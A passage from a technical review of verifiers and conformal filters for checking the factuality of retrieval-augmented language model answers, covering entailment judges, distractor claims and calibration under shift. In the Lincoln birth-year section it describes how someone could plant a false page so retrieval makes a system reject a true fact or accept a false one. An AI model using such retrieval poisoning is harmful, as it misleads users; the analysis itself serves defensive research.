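GPT-4o-mini's 7% appears in a column for false alarms at 95% caught, but Sinha never gives the share of hallucinations it caught. Another reported figure allows an estimate. The F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that were right, was 0.91. In terms of counts,

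F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed).

Sinha tested the judge on 200 answers. If half of them were hallucinated, the judge raised 7 false alarms and, given its F1 of 0.91, caught about 89 of the 100 hallucinations. Catching 95 would have given an F1 of 0.94.

The 100% and 7% figures were therefore probably measured at different catch rates. GPT-4o-mini still seems to have been much better on this dataset. In the simplified model with 40% hard cases, an entailment verifier that caught 89% of hallucinations would flag nearly three quarters of the faithful answers.

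### Where HaluEval's errors came from

The HaluEval errors were produced deliberately, although Sinha describes them as real hallucinations and contrasts them with the synthetic ones on Natural Questions, where each question was paired with an answer from a different document. To collect errors that are hard to recognise, *HaluEval* (2023) instructed ChatGPT to write hallucinated answers in two ways, then had it choose whichever was more plausible and closer to the right answer. In one example, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the hallucinated one is U.S. Highway 70.

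Selecting errors this way can greatly increase false alarms when a verifier must catch a high share of errors. Suppose that 4% of a model's ordinary errors are hard in the sense used above. A verifier can catch 95% of the errors without flagging any true answers, because it can miss all the hard ones and still reach 95%. If someone generates two errors for each question and keeps the harder one, the hard share rises to 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%. To reach 95%, the verifier must now catch some of the hard errors, which raises its false-alarm rate from zero to 36%.

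Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish errors that arise naturally, errors that researchers elicit under arranged conditions, and synthetic errors. They argue that a score depends on both the detector and the dataset, and that scores from different datasets are often not directly comparable. By that reasoning, Sinha's result does not show how an entailment verifier would handle a model's ordinary mistakes. Sinha also plotted scores for RAGTruth, a collection of errors that several models made without being told to, and these overlapped with the scores of faithful answers. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for RAGTruth.

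The result is more relevant to Chen and colleagues' distractor claims, which a model also generated on request and selected for plausibility. If a similar group of those claims is hard to classify by entailment score, that would help explain why empirical factuality fell so sharply and recovered only at very high targets.

### Disagreement about what to flag

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested whether verifiers can tell if a cited passage supports a scientific claim, using 208 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages from SciFact. The AUROC was 0.90 for an entailment model, 0.88 for a three-billion-parameter model trained to check citations (AttrScore-3B) and 0.87 for GPT-4o. With so few pairs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

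The verifiers behaved very differently at their usual thresholds, as the table shows. RAGAS is a set of automated measures for RAG systems, and OpenScholar is a system that answers scientific questions with citations.

| Verifier | Unsupported claims flagged (%) | Supported claims flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 54 |
| OpenScholar's own check | 92 | 50 |
| RAGAS | 96 | 70 |
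| Entailment model | 97 | 75 |

When Goo and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that the verifiers caught the same share of unsupported claims, the numbers of false alarms were similar, although the table alone makes the entailment model seem far too strict and AttrScore-3B far too lenient. A conformal filter makes this kind of adjustment automatically, so a verifier's usual threshold matters much less than how well its scores separate supported from unsupported claims.

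GPT-4o flagged more than half of the supported claims here, although the smaller GPT-4o-mini flagged only 7% of faithful answers on HaluEval. A language model that judges one dataset well may do much worse on another. Both models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better verifiers, but none of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

Goo and colleagues also ran five verifiers on the same cited answers from research assistants. The share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the verifier. On a sample of 300 cited sentences, three of the verifiers mostly agreed about which citations were supported, with agreement between 0.90 and 0.96. Their agreement about which to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30. For two verifiers A and B, this measure is

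agreement = 2 × (flagged by both) / (flagged by A + flagged by B).

For example, if A flags 24 sentences, B flags 36 and they have 9 in common, agreement is 18/60, or 0.30. A would label three quarters of B's flagged sentences as supported.

A difference in strictness alone can produce such a low figure. If one verifier flags 3% of citations and another flags 18%, their agreement cannot exceed 6/21, or 0.29, even if the stricter one flags everything the lenient one does. Calibrating the thresholds may therefore remove part of the disagreement, but some would remain because two verifiers with the same AUROC can make different mistakes. Two filters could both meet a 90% target and still delete different claims from the same answer.

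On SciFact, passages that refuted a claim shared almost as many words with it as passages that supported it, but AttrScore-3B gave the supporting passages an average score of 0.83 and the refuting passages 0.50. Goo and colleagues found that some kinds of unsupported citation are much harder to detect than others, which also affects calibration.

### The cost of checking

A filter has to score every claim in every answer, so the computation for each check adds up. Chen and colleagues estimated the number of calculations needed to read 1,000 tokens and write another 1,000.

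| Model | Calculations (trillions) | Multiple of the document-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Document-level entailment model | 0.49 | 1 |
| Sentence-level entailment model | 1.6 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.8 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 150 | 306 |

They report that document-level entailment is over 100 times more efficient than gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. Their own estimates of the efficiency gain are about 29 times for a single score and about 147 times if gpt-oss-20b scores each claim five times and the filter uses the average, as in most of their experiments. The estimates also assume that the entailment model writes 1,000 tokens when it actually writes none, so the real gain could be larger.

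In Sinha's tests, the entailment model took 8 milliseconds per answer, while the GPT-4o-mini judge took 1.8 seconds and cost $15 per thousand answers. Sinha gives the judge's cost as 30 times that of the averaged scores in one place and 150 times in another, so the exact saving is unclear. A developer could run the entailment model on every claim and send only the uncertain ones to a language model. Sinha suggests such a combination but did not test it. It would still miss any falsehood that the entailment model scores near 1.

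### Signals from inside the model

A verifier can also examine the answering model's internal activity instead of comparing texts. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) use ReDeEP as their main test case in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. ReDeEP measures how much a model relies on the retrieved text and how much on stored knowledge. Its AUROC was 0.73 on RAGTruth answers from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

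Much of this came from recognising the type of task. RAGTruth contains questions, summaries and texts written from structured data. About 86% of the texts written from data contained hallucinations, compared with roughly half of the others. A rule that flagged every text written from data and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71. Within each task, ReDeEP's AUROC was only 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for texts written from data.

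Dubanowska and colleagues also took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on another dataset, SQuAD. The detectors' AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, which is close to chance. They therefore cannot yet reliably replace text-based verifiers, at least when the questions differ from those in training.

### When the verifier reads the false passage too

The entailment tests above assume a sound reference text, but a deployed verifier may read the same false passage that misled the answering model.

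Suppose the retrieved text contains one sentence that gives Abraham Lincoln's birth year as 1809 and another that gives it as 1812. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a sentence giving the same year as a claim entails it with probability 0.98, while a sentence giving the other year contradicts it and has an entailment probability of 0.01. The table shows the results for both claims as the mix of sentences changes.

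| Sentences in the reference | Conservative: 1809 (true) | Conservative: 1812 (false) | Average: 1809 (true) | Average: 1812 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each year | rejected | rejected | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One for 1809, three for 1812 | rejected | rejected | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Only 1812 | rejected | accepted | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Conservative entailment rejects the false year as long as one correct sentence remains, but a single false page makes it reject the true year too. Someone could therefore remove a fact from a system's answers by getting the search to return one page that denies it. Average entailment favors the year that appears more often, so copying a false page several times makes the false year more likely to be accepted. When only the false page is left, both methods accept the false year, 1812, and reject the true one, 1809, which is the correct result for a check of faithfulness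 to the retrieved text.

Document-level and prompted verifiers have no fixed rule for handling conflicting sentences. A language model might have learned from its training data that Lincoln was born in 1809. But Chen and colleagues prompted the model to score a claim 0 if it contradicts the reference, which makes the model less likely to use what it learned.

Their experiments could not have revealed this problem, because a false claim copied from a false reference would generally have been labeled true.

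### Separating faithfulness from factuality

In Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a method called FRANQ treats faithfulness as evidence about a claim instead of as the final verdict. It estimates the probability that a claim *c* is true as

P(c is true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful).

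A small model called AlignScore estimates the probability that the retrieved passages support the claim. If they don't, the claim must have come from the answering model's memory. In long answers, FRANQ uses the answering model's confidence with the passages present for the case where they support the claim. For the case where they don't, it removes the passages from the prompt and measures the probability the answering model assigns to the same words. In short answers, it uses the variation among several sampled answers for both cases.

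These measures are on different scales, so Fadeeva and colleagues convert them into probabilities using labelled examples. They fit separate curves for faithful and unfaithful claims, neither of which ever falls as the score rises.

Suppose a model copies the claim that Lincoln was born in 1812 from a false page. In this example with invented numbers, the claim has a 0.95 probability of being faithful to the page, and the model's own knowledge gives it a 0.2 probability of being true if it is faithful and 0.1 if it isn't. FRANQ's estimate is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.2, while a check of faithfulness alone would give 0.95. FRANQ can also give a high score to a true claim from memory that no passage mentions, so a filter that used it would not have to delete the claim.

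Fadeeva and colleagues tested FRANQ on four sets of short factual questions, with answers from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. In one test, they replaced half the retrieved passages with unrelated ones. In another, they had GPT-4o rewrite half the passages to include plausible errors, such as altered dates or names. The table shows how well each method rejected wrong answers before right ones. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random, and a negative score is worse.

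| Method | Half the passages unrelated | Half the passages false |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness alone (AlignScore) | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Model's memory alone | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Variation in meaning among sampled answers | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| FRANQ | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Checking faithfulness was useless with false passages, as the Lincoln example suggests. FRANQ did best in both tests, but only slightly better than measuring the variation among sampled answers. With false passages, a standard machine-learning classifier given the same three inputs scored 0.47, almost the same as FRANQ. Using information beyond faithfulness helped more than choosing FRANQ over these alternatives.

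The test with false passages also helped FRANQ somewhat, because Fadeeva and colleagues changed the method for it. They used the model's memory to judge claims that the passages supported. The usual measure for short answers can fail with false passages, because a model that copies the same false date every time appears certain. A developer would therefore have to expect false passages in order to choose the better version.

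FRANQ scored much lower on long answers, which claim-by-claim filters are designed for. On a set of 76 questions, at least one version of FRANQ had the best rejection score for each of the four models tested, but those scores ranged from about 0.18 to 0.40. These tests did not include deliberately false passages.

Like Intent-Guided Decoding, FRANQ needs the answering model's token probabilities and depends on what the model has learned. It provides no guarantee by itself, but a conformal filter could use its score instead of an entailment score, as long as the labels record whether claims are true, not just whether the passages support them.

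### With and without trustworthy evidence

A model's memory can be a poor check even when it contains the necessary facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist QA, a test in which models choose between two similar scientists. A description fits both, and a final fact rules one out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who was a foreign member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

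Hu, Tong and colleagues tested several detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Some used only the model's internal activity or the variation among its answers. Others used MiniCheck, a small model that checks claims against a text, and were given accurate profiles of the scientists after Llama had answered. The table gives the AUROC on the full set of questions.

| Detector | Evidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
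| Variation among answers (three methods) | none | 0.53–0.58 |
| Internal activity (three methods) | none | 0.57–0.66 |
| MiniCheck, one-sided | true profiles | 0.81 |
| MiniCheck, comparing the two scientists | true profiles | 0.99 |

The best detector with evidence scored 0.987, compared with 0.657 for the best detector without it. Uncertainty measures performed poorly because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

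Hu, Tong and colleagues warn that the detectors compared here had different information. The evidence was also unusually good, because they wrote the questions from the same profiles and it almost certainly contained the deciding fact. The best detector could also compare the right answer with the only alternative. A factuality filter usually has a single claim and no list of alternatives, so 0.81 is a better guide to what it might achieve with sound evidence.

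The researchers also asked models separately about the deciding fact, for instance whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. When GPT-5.2 used little reasoning, it answered both questions correctly in 58% of the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist. Across the eight combinations of model and reasoning level, the figure ranged from 36% to 80%. Using such questions in a verifier might catch errors that the model's confidence does not reveal, but the verifier would first have to identify the deciding fact.

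The profiles were just as useful when given to the model before it answered. With only the two names, the eight combinations chose wrongly on 2.5% to 37% of the questions. With both profiles in the prompt, six made no mistakes, and the worst chose wrongly on 3.4%. If a developer has evidence this reliable, giving it to the answering model may prevent most of the errors a verifier would otherwise have to catch.

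## Whether calibration with distractors restores the guarantee

If factuality falls because distractors appear in use but not in the labelled calibration answers, the obvious fix is to add some to those answers. Chen and colleagues call this distraction-aware calibration. To test it, they always replaced 25% of the true claims in the test answers with distractors. In the calibration answers they replaced 10%, 25% or 50%, because a developer would have to guess how common distractors will be.

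With distractors in 10% of the calibration data, empirical factuality stayed far below the target. With 25%, it rose to the target, and with 50%, the filter became stricter than necessary. The pattern was the same for three small language models and all three sets of questions. But even when the calibration and test sets had the same share of distractors, the filter returned far more empty answers than when neither set had any. The loss was worst on the mathematics problems, and on the Google queries the filter often left nothing. The paper presents these results as graphs, without exact figures.

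The guarantee was bound to return at 25%. The same model had written the distractors for the calibration and test sets from the same instructions, and the researchers had inserted them at the same rate, so the two sets were exchangeable again and the proof applied. The experiment adds evidence of what is lost in restoring the guarantee.

### Why the threshold rises

An example with invented numbers shows where the price comes from. Suppose that every answer has eight claims, and that each claim has a one in four chance of being a distractor. The verifier scores 60% of true claims above 0.95, but also a fifth of distractors. Any given claim then has a 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 chance of being a distractor that scores above 0.95, and

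P(an answer has at least one such distractor) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^8 ≈ 0.34.

If every answer had exactly two distractors, which is closer to Chen and colleagues' procedure, the figure would be 36%.

With a threshold of 0.95, only 66% of answers would be free of false claims. To reach 90%, the threshold has to rise until the share *p* of distractors that score above it satisfies

(1 − 0.25p)^8 ≥ 0.9,

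which means that *p* can be at most 5.2%. The filter therefore has to delete about three quarters of the distractors that scored above 0.95. If the verifier cannot tell distractors from true claims within that top range, the filter also deletes about three quarters of the true claims there, and the share of true claims it keeps drops from 60% to 16%.

The table extends the example to different guesses about the share of distractors, with a 90% target and an actual share of 25% in use. The first row assumes that calibration on ordinary answers set the threshold at 0.95. Apart from that assumption, the calculation leaves out the model's own mistakes.

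| Distractors in calibration | True claims kept | Non-empty rate | Empirical factuality | Non-vacuous empirical factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | over 99% | 66% | 66% |
| 10% | 39% | 96% | 77% | 76% |
| 25% | 16% | 67% | 90% | 85% |
| 50% | 8% | 42% | 95% | 88% |

The rows follow the same pattern as the experiment. With the right guess, the filter meets its target, but a third of the answers are empty and 15% of the others still contain a distractor. Guessing too high raises factuality by five points but halves the number of true claims the filter keeps.

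Longer answers cost more. With 20 claims instead of eight, the filter could keep only 2.1% of distractors at the same target.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the verifiers cannot distinguish distractors from true claims. But a filter can lose most true claims even when its verifier partly distinguishes the two, if enough distractors score as high as the highest-scoring true claims. In the example, the verifier scores 80% of distractors below 0.95 but only 40% of true claims, and the filter still loses most of the true claims. If only 5% of distractors scored above 0.95, the threshold could stay where it was and the filter would keep 60% of the true claims.

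### Guessing how common distractors are

A developer could estimate the real share of distractors by labelling a random sample of answers from actual use, but could then calibrate on that sample directly, without planting distractors. Planting them is most useful before a system has real users or just after its documents have changed, when nobody can check the guessed share of distractors.

Guessing high is safer than guessing low, as long as the planted distractors are at least as hard to catch as the real ones. Chen and colleagues' experiment could not test that condition, because the distractors in both sets came from the same source. Suppose, in the example above, that the developer plants the right share of distractors but chooses easier ones, so that 5% of them score above 0.95 instead of 20%. About 90% of the calibration answers then have no distractor above 0.95, and the threshold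 stays at 0.95. In use, factuality is 66%, the same as if the developer had planted no distractors.

### Distractors of the wrong difficulty

Goo and colleagues measured this effect with scientific citations. Their system scores how well each cited passage supports its claim and flags low-scoring citations for human review instead of deleting them. It is guaranteed to flag at least a chosen share of unsupported citations. They set the threshold from the scores of citations known to be unsupported, by the same rule that Chakraborty and colleagues apply to relevant snippets.

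They calibrated on QASA, a set of questions about research papers, pairing 1,375 claims with passages from the same paper that did not support them. The system met its targets on other pairs of this kind. They then applied the thresholds to 71 claims from SciFact that people had labelled as unsupported by the passage.

| Target | Threshold | Mismatched QASA passages caught | Human-labelled SciFact cases caught |
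|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

With 71 cases, the 37% catch rate could plausibly be as low as 26% or as high as 48%, but it is clearly well below 90%. The same verifier gave the mismatched QASA passages an average score of 0.20 and the SciFact passages 0.50, because the SciFact passages were about exactly the subject of the claim and contradicted it. Goo and colleagues regard the SciFact passages as close to the hardest cases a real system would meet, so the true catch rate in use is probably between 37% and 90%.

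A threshold of 0.83 catches 90% of the SciFact cases, which Goo and colleagues used in place of a real system's errors because they had not labelled any. That threshold would flag about 46% of the citations that research assistants produced, compared with 2.5% to 6.1% at the original threshold. Even if 18% of these citations were unsupported, which is the highest of the verifiers' estimates, more than half of the flags would fall on sound citations. Goo and colleagues accept that the verifier is then the limiting factor, and that such cases may need a stronger verifier or human review.

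They advise developers to label at least 200 flagged citations from their own system and recalibrate on those. Taken literally, this advice would leave out the hard cases, which score above the threshold and so aren't flagged. The sample should come from all the system's citations, which makes it much larger. If 3% to 18% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 unsupported ones means labelling about 1,100 to 6,700 citations.

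Rounding up when setting the threshold corrects for chance in small samples. With 25 calibration cases and a 90% target, the system caught 92% of similar cases with the correction and 85% without it. The correction does not help when new cases are harder than the calibration cases. Adding more easy cases doesn't help either, because a threshold set on a thousand of them is still precise only for easy cases.

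The same uncertainty applies to planted distractor claims. If they are harder to catch than the false claims a misleading passage produces, the filter is safe but deletes too much. If they are easier to catch, the filter falls short of its target, and the developer can't tell this from the calibration data.

### Reweighting by similarity

Other researchers try to correct for a mismatch without labelling new answers. Each approach relies instead on some other knowledge about what has changed, and none of the papers below tests its approach with distractors.

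Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, use the same idea as CoFact and give more weight to labelled examples whose prompts resemble the new ones. The developer needs a batch of new prompts but not their answers. Software converts every prompt into a vector, and a classifier learns to tell the labelled batch from the new one. With equal numbers in both batches, the weight of a labelled prompt is

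w = P(new | prompt) / P(labelled | prompt).

A labelled prompt gets a weight of 3 if the classifier gives it a 75% chance of being new, and a weight of 1/3 if that chance is 25%. The threshold is then a weighted quantile of the scores.

The calculation also includes an imaginary example with an infinitely bad score, which stands for the unseen case. Its weight equals the largest weight of any labelled example. This makes the method cautious when few examples are relevant. Suppose ten of 100 labelled answers have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. The imaginary example has 1/11 of the total weight, or about 9%. The filter can just meet a 90% target, but to meet a 95% target it would have to delete every claim.

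Lin and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary conformal prediction, coverage fell below the 90% target on some pairs for all 16 models, and on more than half of the pairs for several of them. Reweighting raised the median coverage for every model but made the sets of options somewhat larger, and coverage on some pairs was still below the target.

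This helps when users start asking about something new. It helps much less when someone plants a false page, because the users' questions stay the same, as they did in Hu and Su's experiment with unanimous peers.

A developer could compare the whole prompt instead, including the retrieved passages. But the proof that little coverage is lost assumes that prompts with similar vectors produce similar scores, and distractors are likely to violate this assumption. A page that gives 1809 as the year of Lincoln's birth and a copy that gives 1812 have nearly identical vectors, yet the first leads to a true claim and the second to a false one, both with high scores.

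### Adapting to an unknown mixture

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, assume that the new cases are a mixture of groups already present in the calibration set, in unknown proportions. A classifier estimates the proportion λ_k of each group *k*. The method then finds the smallest threshold *q* for which

Σ λ_k × m_k(q) / (n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

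where n_k is the number of labelled examples in the group and m_k(q) is how many of them score *q* or less.

For a claim filter, the groups could be answers written from sound passages and answers written from misleading ones, with each answer's candidate threshold as its score. Suppose a threshold leaves 96% of answers in the first group free of false claims, but only 66% in the second. If the second group makes up 10% of new answers, 93% of all new answers are free of false claims, which meets a 90% target. If it makes up 30%, the overall rate is 87%, and the threshold has to rise to meet the target.

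This would mean the developer does not have to guess how common distractors are. The simplest version of the proof requires a perfect classifier, but a classifier that always recognised misleading passages would make the filter largely unnecessary, because the developer could remove those passages. Wang and colleagues also prove a version that averages the classifier's estimates over a batch of new cases and requires only the average to be right, even if many individual estimates are wrong. This condition is much easier to meet, though the average has to stay right however the mixture changes.

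Neither version covers distractors of a kind missing from the calibration set, or distractors that are harder to catch than the labelled examples of their kind.

Wang and colleagues used a third version in their test with a language model. It has no proof, needs no group labels, and relies on the labelled questions most similar to the new one. The task was to flag wrong answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to a changing mixture of trivia and mathematics questions. With a single threshold, the share of wrong answers caught was close to the target on average but varied widely between mixtures, and it varied less with the adaptive threshold.

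### How much a mismatch can cost

Barber and colleagues proved in 2023 that conformal prediction loses only a limited amount of coverage when exchangeability fails. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, give the bound as

P(success) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i × d(Z, Zⁱ).

Here *Z* is the sequence of labelled cases followed by the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with labelled case *i* and the new case swapped. The distance *d* is the largest difference between the two sequences in the probability of any event, so it is zero when the cases are exchangeable. Each w̃_i is the weight of labelled case *i*, scaled so that all the weights, including the new case's, add up to 1. With 99 equally weighted labelled cases and a distance of 0.1 for each, the bound allows a loss of 9.9 percentage points, from 90% to about 80%.

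The bound holds for any kind of shift, including distractors, but developers can rarely calculate it because they don't know the distances. The calculation is easier if, say, at most 5% of new answers contain distractors and the rest resemble the labelled ones. Even if every answer with distractors fails, a filter with a 90% target then succeeds at least 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% of the time, close to the general bound of about 85%. Setting the target at 95% would raise the worst case to just over 90%.

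The great advantage of this calculation is that it does not require knowing how hard the distractors are, but it stops working when distractors are common. If 10% of answers contain them, no target below 100% can ensure 90%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, nearly every test answer contained at least one distractor.

Weighting the labelled cases can reduce the loss if some are closer to the new cases than others. Farinhas and colleagues suggest that when conditions drift over time, each case should count slightly less than the one after it, for example 1% less. This would suit a developer who keeps labelling answers after launch, since the latest answers would include the latest distractors. If all the labelled answers predate the distractors, they are equally far from the new ones. Giving them all less weight lowers the loss in the formula, but only by moving weight to the unseen case,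 and the filter ends up deleting everything.

Farinhas and colleagues also extend the bound from success-or-failure outcomes to any bounded loss that never increases as the method becomes more cautious. For a claim filter, this loss could be the number of false claims kept, capped at some maximum. The extended bound would not cover the share of kept claims that are false, because that share can rise when a stricter filter removes a true claim.

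### Training the score for the filter

Even with perfectly matched calibration, how many true claims the filter discards depends on the verifier's scores. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, train the score to keep as many true claims as possible after calibration. Cherian and colleagues had done something similar for claims judged separately, but Hittesdorf and colleagues work with chains of reasoning, where the filter keeps a step only if it also keeps every earlier step that the step depends on.

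Training adjusts a score in small steps and needs to know whether each step helped. An ordinary filter gives little guidance, because a small change in a score usually leaves the same claims above and below the threshold. During training, Hittesdorf and colleagues therefore replace the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. A claim with risk score *r* survives threshold τ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(τ − r)/T)),

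where higher risk makes survival less likely. As *T* approaches zero, this turns back into the sharp cut-off. They smooth the rest of the procedure in the same way, including the choice of threshold, and repeatedly calibrate on one part of the training data while counting the true claims that survive in another. After training, the new score goes into the ordinary filter with its sharp cut-off, so the usual guarantee applies.

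On 202 competition mathematics problems with targets from 92% to 95%, the trained score met each target and kept 60% to 105% more claims than the earlier method, which relied on how often the model repeated a claim when it answered again. The improvement of up to 141% reported in the abstract comes from a 97% target, where the filter kept 1.76 claims per problem instead of 0.73 and narrowly missed the target. Solutions had 7.3 claims on average, so the filter still deleted most of them, and at 98% and 99% it deleted every claim. On FELM, a broader set of 710 problems, the trained score met nine of ten targets and beat the earlier method at six of those nine.

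A standard classifier with the same information, trained only to predict whether each claim was correct, kept almost nothing at strict targets. As in the example with eight claims, a score can be right about most claims and still be useless to the filter if it ranks a few false claims at the top.

The experiments did not include distractors, and there is reason to doubt that the gains would carry over, because much of the trained score came from the structure of the solution. In one case, a correct solution used an uncommon technique that the model seldom repeated. The earlier method deleted all 12 claims, while the new one kept nine. For one of those nine, about 79% of the score came from its position in the solution and its connections to other steps. A distractor claim that replaces a true one can have the same position and connections. Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the score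 may not generalise to reasoning that is well structured but wrong. Training on solutions with planted errors might make the score depend less on structure, but the resulting filter would still need calibration data that matched the errors that occur in use.

### Choosing among whole answers

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, stop editing answers altogether. The model writes several answers to the same question, 20 in their experiments, and another language model rates each claim from 0 to 1, given the claims before it. An answer's score is the product of these ratings. The system discards answers that score below a calibrated threshold and picks one of the rest at random, with some chance of abstaining instead. If a share *s* of the answers passes, the chance of abstaining is

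β / (β + (1 − β)s).

With β set to 0.1, as in the paper, the chance of abstaining is 10% when all 20 answers pass, 31% when five pass, and 100% when none do. Abstaining counts as correct, as an empty answer from a filter does, and the guarantee is the same as a filter's.

In mathematics, where deleting one step can ruin a solution, posterior sampling gave more useful results than Mohri and Hashimoto's filter. At targets of 60% and above, the filter left a large share of solutions incomplete. Posterior sampling produced more complete solutions, and among the answers it did give, the share that were complete rose with the target.

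When posterior sampling returned a biography, a language model acting as judge preferred it to the filtered version, mainly because it was more complete and helpful. When abstentions counted too, the filter scored better, because the judge preferred a heavily cut biography to none. The biographies posterior sampling returned were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim than the filter's non-empty ones.

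These tests did not include distractors either, but posterior sampling could recover a correct answer where a filter could only delete a false one. If two of 20 answers give the year of Lincoln's birth as 1809 and the verifier gives a low score to the 18 that say 1812, posterior sampling can return 1809. It cannot if all 20 answers say 1812, which could happen because the misleading passage is in the prompt every time. And if the verifier is also given the passage and scores 1812 highly, most of the surviving answers will be wrong, and calibration on questions without such passages would not have predicted that error rate.
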